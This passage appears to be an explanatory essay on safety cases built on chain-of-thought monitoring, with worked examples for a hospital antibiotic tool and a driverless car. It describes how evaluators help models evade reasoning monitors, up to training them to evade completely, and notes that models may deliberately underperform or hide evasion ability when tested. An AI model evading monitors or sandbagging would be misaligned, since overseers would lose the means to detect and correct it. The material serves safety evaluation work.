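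Developers test the first part by giving the model dangerous tasks with its reasoning switched off. They must also stop it from reasoning in its reply, or they will overestimate what it can do without written steps. They may underestimate that ability if the model deliberately performs badly, or if it could have used meaningless filler text for extra computation.

For the second part, developers give the model more and more help to hide its reasoning. They explain how the monitor works, suggest ways to evade it and provide private space for planning. Next they use software to search for better evasion instructions, and finally they train the model to evade the monitor. Emmons and colleagues found that enough training let a model evade the monitor completely. Schulz argues that a monitor for a widely used model should withstand every form of help short of training, because the model may come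 across published evasion methods. How much training it should withstand is unresolved.

Schulz raises several objections to his own proposal. A model that recognises a test might hide its ability to evade the monitor. Future models might use words in ways that people can't understand, or reason without words. Each safety argument also covers only one kind of harm, and any way of causing that harm without written reasoning needs a separate safety case.

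The first part of Schulz's argument usually fails in medicine and driving, because a model can recommend the wrong drug or hit a pedestrian without writing anything beforehand. The argument applies better to misconduct that needs a long plan than to the mistakes that doctors and engineers mostly worry about.

AI companies haven't settled how to make such arguments rigorous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the standards of aviation or nuclear power is hard. Outside assessors could supply some of the missing evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that a team from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI testing claims, including the claim that reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. OpenAI may ask the team to leave confidential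 details out of the published report, but it may not ask for omissions simply because a finding is unfavourable. A hospital could cite such a report for claims it can't test itself, if the report covered the model version the hospital uses.

### A safety case for a hospital tool

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that reads the charts of adults with simple bladder infections and recommends an antibiotic, with reasons. A doctor approves every prescription. The provider hosts the model and withholds its raw reasoning, so the doctor sees only the explanation in the reply. The hospital's safety case could make five claims:

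| Claim | Evidence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is suitable for at least 99% of patients | Pharmacists who can't see the explanation find no errors in 300 randomly chosen past cases | Limit the tool to simpler cases or don't launch it |
| The explanation helps doctors reject unsuitable drugs | A trial with planted errors in the same clinic | Show facts from the chart instead |
| Insurance and similar details don't change the advice | Repeated runs of records that differ in one detail | Remove those details from the input |
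| Dangerous combinations don't reach patients | Software that checks every prescription against allergies, kidney function and current medicines | A pharmacist checks each prescription |
| Patients do at least as well as before | A comparison of serious drug reactions and return visits in clinics with and without the tool | Withdraw the tool |

The software in the fourth row doesn't use the model's explanation, so a persuasive explanation that leaves something out can't affect its result. Suppose the model's advice is unsuitable for 1% of patients, the software misses 10% of those cases, and doctors follow the advice in 30% of the cases it misses. If these failures are independent, 3 patients in 10,000 get an unsuitable drug. If the doctors also miss everything the software misses, the figure is 1 in 1,000. The model, the software and the doctor could all miss an allergy that nobody recorded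 in the chart, so the hospital should plan for the higher figure. To show that fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, it would need about 3,000 patients without one, which takes five months at 20 patients a day.

The hospital shouldn't claim that its staff would notice misconduct by reading the explanations. It depends on the provider for that, since the provider can monitor the raw text. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak recommends measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions about training and deployment. The hospital could ask in its contract for the results for the exact model and settings it uses.

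The contract should also fix the model version and require that the hospital be told of any change. Before switching, the hospital would repeat the pharmacists' review on new cases and rerun the paired records. It would repeat the trial with doctors if the new model made different kinds of errors or its explanations were different. A more capable model needs these tests as much as any other. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI wants companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed limits on capability.

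### A safety case for a driving model

Suppose a carmaker wants to use a model like Alpamayo-1.5 on fixed city routes, at up to 50 km/h and with nobody behind the wheel. The carmaker has to show that the car is at least as safe there as a careful human driver, and its argument should depend as little as possible on the model's visible reasoning.

The main protection would be a separate braking system that calculates safe distances and can override the model. Mayumu and colleagues propose something similar, with formal safety rules that take over when a monitor of the model's reasoning has low confidence. Keeping the rules active all the time would be safer, since a monitor can have high confidence even when it is wrong. The braking system also needs its own sensors, such as radar, because mud on a shared camera could impair both systems at once.

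The carmaker can test this protection in simulation by repeatedly inserting a sentence that falsely states the road is clear, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but with the separate braking system switched on. If the car completed 30,000 varied scenes without a collision, that would support a collision rate below 1 in 10,000 for scenes like those. At 6.4 seconds each, the scenes would total only about 53 hours of simulated driving. The simulator may differ from the street, so the carmaker would repeat a smaller set on a closed track with dummy pedestrians.

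A monitor that compares the system's written reasoning with the car's planned path could provide an extra warning. The carmaker would first have to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms in ordinary driving. At ten plans a second, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of plans would raise 360 false alarms an hour. The car might therefore respond to a single alarm by recording the plan, and slow down only if the mismatch persisted.

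For investigations, the carmaker would store the reasoning text with the images, sensor data and planned path. It would also publish, for each kind of scene, how much the path changes when engineers reverse the text's meaning. If reversing the meaning changed the path no more than paraphrasing the text did, the carmaker should include a warning in the stored records not to treat the text as a cause of the planned path.

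After release, the carmaker would track minor collisions and emergency braking, because deaths are too rare to reveal problems early. Results from editing the text don't carry over from one version to the next, since Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 responded differently to the same edits. The carmaker would repeat the simulations and the text edits for every update, adding new scenes each time so that engineers couldn't tune the model to the test. It would also have to keep a working copy of every version it had released, because an investigator can replay a crash only with the model that was driving.
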